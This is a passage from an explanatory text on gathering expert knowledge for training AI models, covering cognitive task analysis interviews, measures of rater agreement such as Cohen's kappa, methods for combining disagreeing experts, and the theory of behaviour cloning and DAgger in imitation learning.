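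Experts also need to be free to say "I don't know". Ericsson and Simon retell an experiment in which a boy used patterns on a display to predict correctly whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he did not know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that contradicted the actual signals. An annotation form that requires a rationale for every label puts experts under the same pressure to give an explanation they may not have.

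### Cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interviewing and observation techniques for finding the decisions and cues behind skilled work. One of the most widely used is the critical decision method, in which the interviewer goes through one real incident four times. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) describes the method for researchers who study managers, but it needs little change for use in a hospital.

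The interviewer prepares by reading manuals and written procedures. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, points out that asking an expert in aerial photographs "What is limestone?" would waste the expert's time. But documents leave out some of the methods experts use. One weather forecaster told her interviewers that she predicted when fog would lift by looking towards downtown and counting the floors she could see. If the tenth floor was still invisible at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. Hoffman doubts that a formal procedure would ever allow such a rule, even though it was useful. Other unwritten methods break the official rules, so an expert may hesitate to describe them to a stranger.

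The interview starts with a difficult case in which the expert made the decision and affected the outcome. Difficult cases work well because the expert had to think about them, so the important steps are more likely to have passed through short-term memory. The expert tells the whole story with as little interruption as possible. The interviewer then warns the expert to expect mistakes and tells the story back, and the expert corrects it. Together they build a timeline and mark the points where things could have gone another way.

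The third pass goes through these points with prepared questions, called probes. Brown and colleagues list many, including these:

- What were you looking at?
- Which pieces of information mattered most, and which least?
- Did you consider any other course of action, and why did you not take it?
- Was there any information you would have liked to have?

The question about other courses of action is especially valuable for training data because a finished piece of work doesn't show which options the expert rejected. The wording of the probes also matters. A nurse could easily say yes to "Did his skin colour worry you?" without remembering anything about his skin. "What were you looking at?" is less leading. By Ericsson and Simon's reasoning, the best evidence would be the nurse mentioning his skin in the first telling, before anyone had asked.

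On the fourth pass, the interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as how a novice might have handled the case. The answers can reveal common mistakes, but Ericsson and Simon would give these answers the least weight because the expert is imagining events, not remembering them. It is better to record them as the expert's opinions and test them later.

The interviewer then repeats the process with other experts and compares the results. Brown and colleagues set the minimum at three to five experts. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 studies of trainees. Seven of the studies described how they had collected the knowledge, and all seven used more than one expert. Three of these then used a modified Delphi process, in which experts typically comment on a draft over several rounds until they agree. The other four used document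 reviews or discussion. Interviewing the experts separately first helps, because a second expert who has read the first one's account may just approve it.

The last step is to try the result on new cases. An experiment described by Ericsson and Simon suggests how. People learned to sort items into categories and wrote down the rule they were using, in about eight words on average. A week later, they sorted the items again using their written rules, and so did strangers who had not taken part before. The writers' second sorting agreed more closely with the strangers' sorting than with their own first one. Evidently, they had known something they did not write down. A hospital could run a similar check by giving one nurse's notes to another nurse, having both score 20 new cases for urgency, and seeing where their scores differ.

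In another kind of test, the expert only makes predictions. In temporal occlusion, a researcher stops a recording just before a turning point and asks the viewer what will happen next, or what to do about it. Skilled tennis players, for instance, predict the direction of a serve better than novices when they can see only part of it. *Developing and preliminary testing of temporal occlusion decision scenarios in dynamic contexts* (McGuigan, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes scenes of this kind made for Swedish police patrols. Experienced police teachers rated ten scenarios, and the researchers filmed six and kept four. They have not yet tested whether experts do better than novices on these scenes. The technique is attractive because a correct prediction can reveal a skill that the expert can't describe, although it doesn't show which cue the expert used.

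### From "urgency 2" to a full training record

The case of the man with the aching jaw shows how much an expert could explain about a single decision. The nurse scored him "urgency 2" and typed only a short description. An invented interview with her might add the following.

| Part of the record | Content | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Urgency 2 | The nurse's decision |
| Action | ECG within ten minutes; keep him where staff can see him | Her advice at the time |
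| First reason | "Jaw pain with sweating can mean a heart attack" | Her own words, straight afterwards |
| Missing facts | His face was grey, and he stopped to rest between the door and the desk | "What were you looking at?" |
| Rejected: urgency 4, dental | Biting did not make the pain worse | "Did you consider anything else?" |
| Rejected: urgency 1 | He was alert and talking normally | The same question |
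| What would change the score | Pain only on biting and no sweating would make it urgency 4 | A "what if" question, so an opinion until tested |
| Second expert | Also urgency 2, but would ask about diabetes, which can make a heart attack less painful | A separate interview |
| Fresh case | A woman with jaw pain, sweating and normal colour: a colleague using the notes says 3, the nurse says 2 | A test of the notes |
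| Outcome | Tests confirmed a heart attack | Hospital records |

The new case shows a fault in the notes, which made grey skin sound necessary when jaw pain and sweating were enough for this nurse. She might never have noticed this herself, because the notes matched what she remembered about the man.

The missing facts belong in both the patient description and the rationale. If the developer leaves them out of the description, the model will train on a rationale that mentions a grey face missing from its input, and it may learn to invent such details for other patients. The hospital may also need to change its form so that nurses record skin colour.

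The interview also yields comparisons, since each rejected score is a worse answer here than 2. The column of sources is worth keeping because a developer may want to train on what the nurse saw but leave out her speculation about what would have changed her mind.

### What the extra effort buys

In the cricothyrotomy study, the interviewers first asked each expert to describe the operation without help, and the experts named 44% of the 46 steps on average. Prompting raised the average to 66%, which still left out about a third of the steps.

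Adding experts should help, and a simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much. If each expert independently mentions a share $p$ of the steps, then $n$ experts together mention

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

of them. With $p = 0.44$, two experts would cover 69% of the steps, three 82% and five 94%. With prompting, where $p = 0.66$, two would cover 88% and three 96%. A single well-prompted expert would therefore be worth almost as much as two unprompted ones, and most of the benefit would come from the first three. These figures are probably too optimistic because experts are not independent. Practice makes many of the same steps automatic for all of them, so they tend to forget the same things. Sullivan and colleagues cite a range of two to five experts from other fields and say that nobody knows the right number for surgery.

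The best evidence that the recovered knowledge is useful comes from human learners. Edwards and colleagues combined the randomised trials and found that surgical trainees taught with material from cognitive task analysis scored 1.36 standard deviations higher on knowledge than conventionally taught trainees, and 2.06 higher on technique. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee taught with this material would outscore about 91% of conventionally taught trainees on knowledge and 98% on technique. Brown and colleagues cite a broader meta-analysis of 20 studies that found a smaller effect of 0.87 standard deviations, equivalent to outscoring about 81% of the comparison group.

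The surgical estimates are uncertain. Each comes from four small trials, and the 95% interval for technique runs from 1.17 to 2.96. Edwards and colleagues also had some concern about bias, partly because the study protocols were not available. Medical students gained no clear benefit in the two trials that tested their technique, perhaps because they knew too little surgery to use the detail. The same material can therefore help one learner and not another, and experts often misjudge which. A language model is a very different learner from a surgical trainee, so we can't tell from these results how much it would gain.

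Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their analysis took about 30 hours, and they cite a figure of 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise captured. Developers could not spend that long on every training example. It makes more sense to study a few dozen difficult cases closely, then use the findings to improve the forms and questions given to experts for thousands of ordinary cases.

### When to record instead of asking

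Interviews depend on memory, and an expert may invent a rationale to make a past decision look better. Brown and colleagues acknowledge both problems but say that cognitive task analysis does not try to establish exactly what happened or which decision was correct. That may be good enough for research on how managers think, but a developer needs more, because a model trained on a mistaken account may repeat the mistake with real patients.

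Experts also have some knowledge that no question can elicit. Ericsson and Simon say that the detailed steps of perception and movement do not generally enter short-term memory, so a surgeon can't report the small adjustments of her hand. A recording of the hand and the instrument can capture them. Experts also struggle to say how much each cue should count, as the soybean pathologists did. When thinking aloud, people tend to fall silent under a heavy mental load, which may happen at the moment that matters most.

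Recorded behaviour is therefore the better source when experts make a decision quickly and often, and the record contains the cues they respond to. Interviews are more useful for rare decisions, options the expert rejected, and cues nobody wrote down. The two also work well together. Sullivan and colleagues' interviewer reviewed the films of the surgeons at work before questioning them, and an interviewer with a record of where an expert was looking could ask about something she never mentioned. For the triage model, the hospital could train on thousands of past urgency scores and outcomes, and use interviews mainly to find out what the nurses saw that the typed descriptions left out.

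## Combining experts who disagree

Nurses often give the same patient different scores, and how a developer should settle on one training label depends on why they disagree. Asking more nurses will probably fix the label if one nurse misread the description. But if the description didn't mention that the patient's face was grey, more scores will only show how each nurse guesses.

### Measuring disagreement

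Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two experts give the same verdict. It is too generous a measure, because two people who guess at random will also agree on some cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each expert uses each verdict. Suppose two lawyers compare pairs of memos and prefer the same memo 71% of the time. If each lawyer picks the first memo half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance. Kappa is then (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.42, which means their agreement is 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

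Chance agreement rises when one verdict is much more common than the other. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked five language models' answers to 200 questions as correct or incorrect. On average, two physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.612. They agreed more often about a weak model, Gemma 3 4B, than about the larger Gemma 3 27B (89.1% against 82.9%), but kappa was lower for the weak model (0.618 against 0.656). Only 13.6% of the weak model's answers were correct, so two physicians who marked most answers incorrect would agree on most of them by chance.

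When almost all verdicts are the same, kappa can be near zero or even negative although raters usually agree. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.01 for two groups of raters who gave identical scores 97.05% of the time. If two nurses each judge that 2 of 100 patients are unsafe to send home, but never pick the same patient, they agree on 96 patients. Chance would give 96.08, so kappa is −0.02. The low kappa reflects the nurses' failure to agree on a single unsafe patient. Researchers often dismiss such a result as a quirk of the formula, but it is a fair warning if the rare verdict is the dangerous one.

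The way ties are counted also affects agreement rates. For GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, professionals compared a model's work with a human's without knowing which was which. Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement between professionals, and 66% between professionals and an automated grader. They scored a preference for the model as 1, a preference for the human as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two scores. If one professional chose a tie and another had a preference, that therefore counted as half an agreement. If this happened in one in five pairs of professionals' verdicts, only 61% of the pairs would have matched exactly.

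A kappa of 0.42 is therefore only a rough guide to how well GDPval's professionals agreed. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report kappa because they consider it less directly applicable to ordered scores like theirs, although weighted versions of kappa exist for such scores. The agreement expected by chance also differs between models. GPT-4o's work beat the human's in only 12.5% of comparisons. Leaving ties aside, two graders who chose at random, each picking the human's work 87.5% of the time, would agree 78% of the time. This may partly explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models.

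When other professionals reviewed a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, about 23% of their ratings put GPT-5's work ahead. A developer who trained on single verdicts from the original graders would therefore be training on many that a second professional would reverse.

### Why experts agree on facts but not on quality

Experts can agree almost perfectly if someone has already decided what they should look for. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, describe a Google DeepMind test of professional work with visual files such as blueprints and X-rays. Three experts independently checked a model's work on each of 50 tasks against a rubric. Pairs of experts gave the same pass or fail verdict on 99.8% of the criteria, compared with 57.6% expected by chance, and a version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.996. Each criterion named the expected value or feature, so the experts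 only had to check whether it was there. The study also covered only heavily weighted criteria about facts, figures and structure.

Agreement was much lower when graders chose their own criteria. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), three trained graders each wrote a rubric for the same ten business-school questions, using the same case and instructor's solution, and then scored a model's answers. Only 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and one answer received scores from 0% to 100%. Ten answers is a small sample, but the difference from the 99.8% is very large.

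An expert who rates overall quality has to decide what matters and how much while rating, usually without stating those decisions. A rubric's writer makes them beforehand, and other experts can then apply them almost identically. Much of the disagreement is then about what the rubric should contain, so high agreement in applying it is weak evidence that the experts would have written the same one.

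Other studies from 2026 fall between these extremes. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) measured how consistently raters ranked doctors and two AI systems in ten repeated scenarios. Checklists written for each case gave fairly stable rankings, with correlations from 0.545 to 0.915, but several broad ratings, such as how clearly the doctor explained things, were unreliable. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts reached a kappa of 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 on how much it endorsed the user's view. Philipp and colleagues' ten physicians agreed fairly well about which answers were correct. They agreed much less when rating the questions as easy, medium or hard, scoring 0.208 on a measure similar to kappa, perhaps because how hard a question seems may depend on the physician's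 specialty.

Some of this apparent disagreement comes from how people use a scale. In *DischargeBench* (2026), one physician gave 42 of 45 conversations the top score for clarity, while another tended to score about a point lower. On clarity and clinical relevance, they gave the same score 40–55% of the time but were within one point 85–90% of the time. A developer can remove a constant difference like this by subtracting each physician's average from their scores. Asking physicians to compare two conversations also avoids the problem, since one who scores everything a point lower still puts them in the same order.

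Experts can also disagree about factual criteria when an answer only implies something. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two groups of Chinese physicians judged whether answers from 11 models met specific criteria, with each group making 82,500 decisions. Agreement averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model, measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The cases with the lowest agreement often involved plausible answers that didn't explicitly state something, such as when to seek emergency care. One physician may give credit for what the answer implies, while another requires it to be stated.

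### Three causes of disagreement and what to do about them

Experts may disagree because someone made a careless error, because the task was ambiguous, or because they hold different professional views. A single round of ratings can't distinguish these causes, since all three produce the same split between "urgency 2" and "urgency 3". To find the cause, the developer needs to go back to the nurses with the same case.

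| What happens when the nurses score the case again | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse contradicts her own earlier score | Careless error | Collect more ratings and take the majority |
| The nurses repeat their scores, but agree once they have a missing fact or a clearer instruction | Ambiguous task | Rewrite the description or the instructions |
| The nurses know the same facts, understand the question in the same way and still differ | A real difference of professional view | Keep the spread of answers as the target |

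The best data on how much each cause matters comes from HealthBench, the set of health questions with expert-written rubrics. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether answers met the criteria. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between physicians, such as some grading more strictly than others, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Leaving out the seven most unusual graders reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion accounted for another 15.8% of the variation, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and from chance.

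When a question lacked context or had unclear wording, the odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high, which would raise a disagreement rate of 20% to 39%. When medicine had no settled answer, the odds hardly changed (1.01 times as high). This is surprising, since one would expect doctors to disagree more when the evidence is unsettled. Perhaps they agree that a good answer to such a question should acknowledge the uncertainty. Rewriting unclear questions therefore looks more useful than adding graders, but it would not bring disagreement close to zero, because ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation. Most of the rest remains unexplained. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate occasional mistakes from stable differences of opinion.

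Repeat rating works well for correcting slips. Philipp and colleagues gave each of a further 3,600 questions to two physicians, and a tenth member of the panel rated any answer on which the first two did not settle the verdict. This third rating settled 2,537 of 2,770 such answers, or 91.6%. But a settled label may still be wrong. If the first two physicians held different professional views, the label depends on which view the third happened to share. The study also let physicians abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge, which keeps some guesses out of the data. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest.

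To keep a real difference of view, the developer can train on the proportions instead of the majority verdict. Suppose ten nurses score the man with the aching jaw, and seven say urgency 2 while three say urgency 3. The target $q$ is then 0.7 for urgency 2 and 0.3 for urgency 3, and training lowers

$$L = -\sum_{l} q_l \log p_l$$

where $p_l$ is the probability the model gives to score $l$. The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the nurses' proportions. A majority label would instead push the model towards complete certainty about urgency 2. With the proportions, the hospital can see that nurses would argue about this patient, and it may decide to have a senior nurse look at him.

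Proportions need many ratings per case, because two nurses can only produce a split of 0, 50 or 100%. They are also unsuitable when the disagreement comes from careless errors, since the model would learn to expect those errors as if they were legitimate opinions. A developer also can't average written advice such as "do an ECG" and "send him to a dentist". One solution is to have the experts write an answer that sets out the disagreement and explains what would settle it.

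### Estimating each expert's errors without an answer key

Majority voting treats every nurse as equally reliable. If the hospital has test cases with known answers, it can weight each nurse's vote by their accuracy on those cases, but often it has none. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model that estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together, using only the ratings. They applied it to the ratings of several anaesthetists who had judged whether patients were fit for surgery.

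Each nurse $k$ has a table of probabilities $\theta^{(k)}_{jl}$, the chance that she gives label $l$ when the true label is $j$. Let $\pi_j$ be the share of all cases whose true label is $j$, and let $y_{ik}$ be nurse $k$'s label for case $i$. If the nurses' errors are independent once we fix the true label $T_i$, then

$$P(T_i = j \mid \text{ratings}) \propto \pi_j \prod_k \theta^{(k)}_{j,\,y_{ik}}$$

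The calculation goes round in a loop:

1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as the truth and count how often each nurse gives each label, which yields her error rates.
3. Use the error rates in the formula to work out new probabilities for the true labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting each case by these probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

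Suppose the loop settles on the following values. One case in five is truly urgent. Nurse A calls 90% of urgent cases urgent and only 5% of the others. Nurses B and C are much less accurate: they catch 60% of urgent cases and raise a false alarm on 30% of the others. For a new patient, A says "urgent" while B and C say "not urgent". The odds that he is urgent are

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05} \times \frac{0.40}{0.70} \times \frac{0.40}{0.70} \approx 1.47$$

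which is a probability of about 60%. The majority would have sent him to wait, but the model sides with nurse A because she rarely raises a false alarm.

The full table of an expert's errors is more useful than a single accuracy score. For example, a nurse who always scores cases one step too urgent has an accuracy of zero, but a model that has learned this pattern can work out the correct score from each of her labels.

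The method needs at least three raters on the same cases. With two nurses and a yes-or-no label, the ratings supply three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: the share of urgent cases and two error rates for each nurse. With three nurses, there are seven numbers and seven unknowns. HealthBench had a median of two physicians per case.

The assumption most likely to fail is that experts make errors independently. If nurses B and C trained at the same hospital and both learned to treat jaw pain as a dental problem, they will make the same mistakes. The model would count their agreement as evidence that they are right and give nurse A a high error rate for contradicting them. The model also assumes that every case has one true label, so it counts a minority's defensible professional view as an error. A developer should settle whether that assumption holds before running the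 model, and afterwards test the model on at least a few cases with known outcomes.

### How a model can beat the experts it copies

Independent errors partly cancel out when people vote. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

The group is therefore right 78.4% of the time, and a group of five would be right 83.7% of the time. If the judges share all their errors, they always give the same answer, and the majority is right only 70% of the time. If they share their judgement on half the cases and are independent on the rest, the majority is right 74.2% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, which may happen on hard cases, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

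Language models seem to share many of their errors. Philipp and colleagues also used nine models as judges and searched for the combination whose majority vote agreed best with the physicians. The best panel of five reached a kappa of 0.6947, compared with 0.6936 for its strongest member. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five model judges in which pooling their verdicts also brought limited improvement. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, so a vote among the four could not have corrected their leniency.

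Averaging can also improve on one person, as Goldberg's statistical models of clinicians did. Such a model treats a clinician's judgement as a stable rule plus noise:

$$\text{judgement} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + \varepsilon$$

Here the $x$ values are the cues, such as scores on parts of a personality test. The $w$ values are the weights the clinician usually gives those cues, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, meaning whatever varied that day. Fitting the model to many judgements recovers the weights and leaves out the noise.

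Even the clinician's weights may matter less than one would expect. In the 1970s the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested models whose weights were random, except that each cue moved the prediction in the right direction. On average these models predicted at least as well as the experts, and models with equal weights did better still. The experts' main contribution, as with the soybean pathologists, was knowing which cues to look at and what each one indicated. But these models still miss any cue that nobody recorded, such as a patient's grey face.

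ClinConsensus may contain a modern version of Goldberg's result. Zheng and colleagues trained a small language model on physicians' verdicts and tested it on answers from 11 models it had not seen in training. Its verdicts matched those of the two physician groups with macro-F1 scores of 0.844 and 0.808, while the groups matched each other with an average score of only 0.772. We would expect this if training had averaged out individual physicians' slips. But the comparison has no independent right answer, so the model may be more consistent than the physicians without being more accurate.

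Comparisons with a consensus need particular care for the same reason. In Philipp and colleagues' study, a physician's kappa averaged 0.612 with one colleague but 0.709 with the majority of the other nine. The best model judge reached 0.694 against the physicians' consensus, and the fair comparison for that score is 0.709. Comparing it with 0.612 would make the model look better than a physician.

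### Evidence from chess

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration that a generative model can outperform all the people it imitates. The researchers trained small language models to predict the next move in records of human chess games from the website Lichess. Each model was trained only on games between players rated below a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training included no reward for winning, no explanation of the rules and no view of the board.

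The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. In its usual form, a temperature of $\tau$ changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose a model gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the last one is a blunder. A temperature of $\tau = 1$ leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the model blunders one time in five. At $\tau = 0.5$ they become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and close to zero the model almost always plays the first move. Since the probabilities reflect how often players chose each move, a very low temperature amounts to a majority vote among them.

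Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a perfect imitator at a temperature of $\tau = 1$ can't beat its best teacher, because its expected score is the average of its teachers' scores. The experiments were consistent with the theory. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

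For the model with the 1000 cutoff, a low temperature raised the share of positions where it chose the best move from 22.6% to 29.6%. It also raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, with gains of more than 5 points in some. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. If they blunder in different ways, the sensible move still gets the most votes.

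The researchers think the 1500 model failed because the players it learned from were too alike. They think a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 who does. Stronger players did choose from a narrower range of moves in common positions, as this explanation predicts. But with only three models, other explanations are possible. Both successful models got no higher than about 1500, so that may be the limit for a small model that isn't shown the board.

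For the triage model, these results suggest collecting scores from nurses with different training and experience, who are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also show that the hospital can record disagreement and still get a firm answer. A model trained on the proportion of nurses who gave each score can show how contested a case is, and at a low temperature it will nearly always give the majority's score.

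*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, distinguishes this averaging from two other ways a model can surpass the experts it learns from: picking the right expert for each question, and combining knowledge that is spread across experts. Averaging alone can't produce a move that none of the players would have considered, and Zhang and colleagues state explicitly that their chess models offer no evidence of such novelty. To go beyond the experts' combined knowledge, a model usually needs another source of feedback, such as a reinforcement learning reward that doesn't depend on the experts' choices.

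## Imitating expert actions step by step

The chess models in *Transcendence* learned one move at a time but had to play whole games, in which each move changed the later positions. A robot folding a shirt and a program steering a car have the same problem. Unlike a wrong triage score, which affects one patient, a small steering error also changes the next situation, perhaps into one that no expert ever demonstrated.

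### How small errors grow

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning of an expert's actions from the situations in which the expert took them. Suppose an expert performs a task $n$ times, taking $H$ steps each time. At step $h$ of run $i$, the expert is in situation $x_h^i$ and takes action $a_h^i$. From the set $\Pi$ of policies that the model can represent, training picks the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability:

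$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i \mid x_h^i)}$$

Training minimises a quantity called the log loss. SFT does the same calculation, treating the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

The network steering Pomerleau's van could drift off course after a small mistake. A careful driver stays in the middle of the lane, so nearly every recorded camera image shows the road from there. If the network steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from a position the driver never occupied. The network has little training on images like that, so its next action will probably be worse, and the van drifts further. The network's error rate on the driver's recordings doesn't measure this problem, because those images come from the driver's path rather than the network's.

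A learner that makes a mistake on 1% of steps finishes a 100-step task without error $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of the time. The expected number of wrong steps is only 1 if the learner recovers immediately after each mistake, but about 37 if the first mistake makes every later step wrong too.

The classical worst-case bound is higher still. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

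$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + H^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $\varepsilon$ is the learner's error rate in situations the expert visits. With $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, as much as getting every step wrong. A linear bound, $H\varepsilon$, would allow 1. The quadratic bound is not just pessimistic, since Ross and colleagues cite problems in which the cost really does grow with the square of the task's length.

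### Letting the learner make its own mistakes

To get the linear bound, Ross and colleagues changed where the training data come from. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels each situation the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
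4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole pool.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

In the early rounds, the expert can also control some of the steps, so that a bad first policy doesn't waste labels on situations that a better one would never reach. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

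$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uH\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy in $\Pi$ could achieve in the situations reached during the $N$ rounds, and the last term is a constant that doesn't grow with $H$. Whether the bound is linear in $H$ depends on $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a car drifts towards the edge of its lane, a good driver can correct this in a few steps, so $u$ is small and the bound is linear. If the car goes over a cliff, no driver can recover, so $u$ may be as large as $H$ and the bound is quadratic again.

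DAgger also requires a lot of labeling from the expert. Ten rounds of 50 runs, each 100 steps long, would require 50,000 labels. The expert must say what to do in situations they would have avoided, often without controlling what happens next. For a driver, this means turning a steering wheel that isn't connected to the car. The learner must also be free to make real mistakes, which is acceptable in a video game but not in a hospital.

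These demands matter less when the expert is a program. *DreamVLA* (2026) applied DAgger to a simulated humanoid robot, using a controller as the expert. On one task, a policy trained on 200 of the controller's runs never succeeded. Three rounds of DAgger brought the total to 800 runs and raised the success rate to 54%, but a policy trained on 800 of the controller's own successful runs still never succeeded. The gains were smaller on two tasks where the first policy already succeeded more than half the time. DAgger raised the success rate from 51% to 60% on one and from 59% to 69% on the other, while training on the same amount of data from the controller's own runs gave 54% and 57%.

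### When a longer task needs no more demonstrations

For years, researchers took the quadratic bound as evidence that behaviour cloning was fundamentally worse than interactive methods such as DAgger on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the gap came from the way earlier work had analysed it. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ a policy trained with log loss falls short of the expert's total reward by at most

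$$\frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the range of the total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set. The length $H$ doesn't appear. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and there are a million candidate policies. To be 95% sure that the learner's success rate is within 10 percentage points of the expert's, 1,400 demonstrations are enough, whether the task has ten steps or a thousand. (A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so this isn't a recipe for a real project.)

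The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. Until their first disagreement, the learner and the expert are in the same situations. The chance that the learner ever departs from the expert is therefore the same on the expert's path as on the learner's own. Log loss on complete demonstrations limits that chance directly. This is consistent with the 37% calculation, which assumed that the error rate stayed at 1% per step however long the task was. Keeping the chance of any error in a 100-step run below 10% requires an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

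Task length matters again if reward accumulates at every step, or if the learner has a separate policy for each step and can't use at step 50 what it learned at step 3. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the upper bound on the learner's shortfall grows as follows:

| | One policy shared by all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed range, such as success or failure | Doesn't depend on $H$ | Grows with $H$ |
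| Up to one point of reward at every step | Grows with $H$ | Grows with $H^2$ |

Almost all modern systems use the same network at every step. Foster and colleagues proved that, for these systems, no interactive method can do better in general without further assumptions.

Experts who vary their actions in the same situation are harder to copy. With a success-or-failure reward, the number of demonstrations needed still doesn't depend on the task's length, but halving the learner's shortfall relative to the expert can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. With a reward at every step, the number needed can grow with the square of the task's length, $H^2$, even when all steps share a policy.

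Foster and colleagues also trained policies to walk in a simulator and to play an Atari game, and the learners' shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Results on text generation were similar but less clear-cut. The theory assumes that the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, which is often untrue in robotics, where actions are continuous and the recorded demonstrations may leave out information the expert responded to. DAgger's large advantage in *DreamVLA* therefore does not necessarily contradict the theory.

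### Actions that are never exactly right

A learner can match a chess move or a word exactly. But if the expert turns a robot's wrist by 30 degrees, the learner may turn it by 29.9 or 30.2, making a small error at every step. The outcome then depends on whether these errors shrink or grow. If an error of 0.1 millimetres grew by 10% at each step, it would reach about 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially like this even in a stable system, where disturbances fade by themselves. In their construction, the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which of two systems it is in, and the expert actions that keep one steady would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. The result covers any learner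 whose actions depend smoothly on the current situation alone, apart from random noise of a fixed kind. If the system itself can be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's normal demonstrations can avoid this growth in the worst case. Worst cases may be rare in practice, since the simulated walker that Foster and colleagues used also had continuous actions.

Two common practices in robotics help keep errors from compounding. In action chunking, the policy predicts a series of actions and carries out several of them before using a new observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable. Many robot arms meet this condition because a separate controller holds the arm to its target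 position. For less stable systems, the developer can add small random disturbances while the expert works and record the action the expert intended. The data then show how the expert gets back on course, without repeated rounds of labelling. Some runs must stay undisturbed, or the learner copies a path that has drifted from the expert's normal one.

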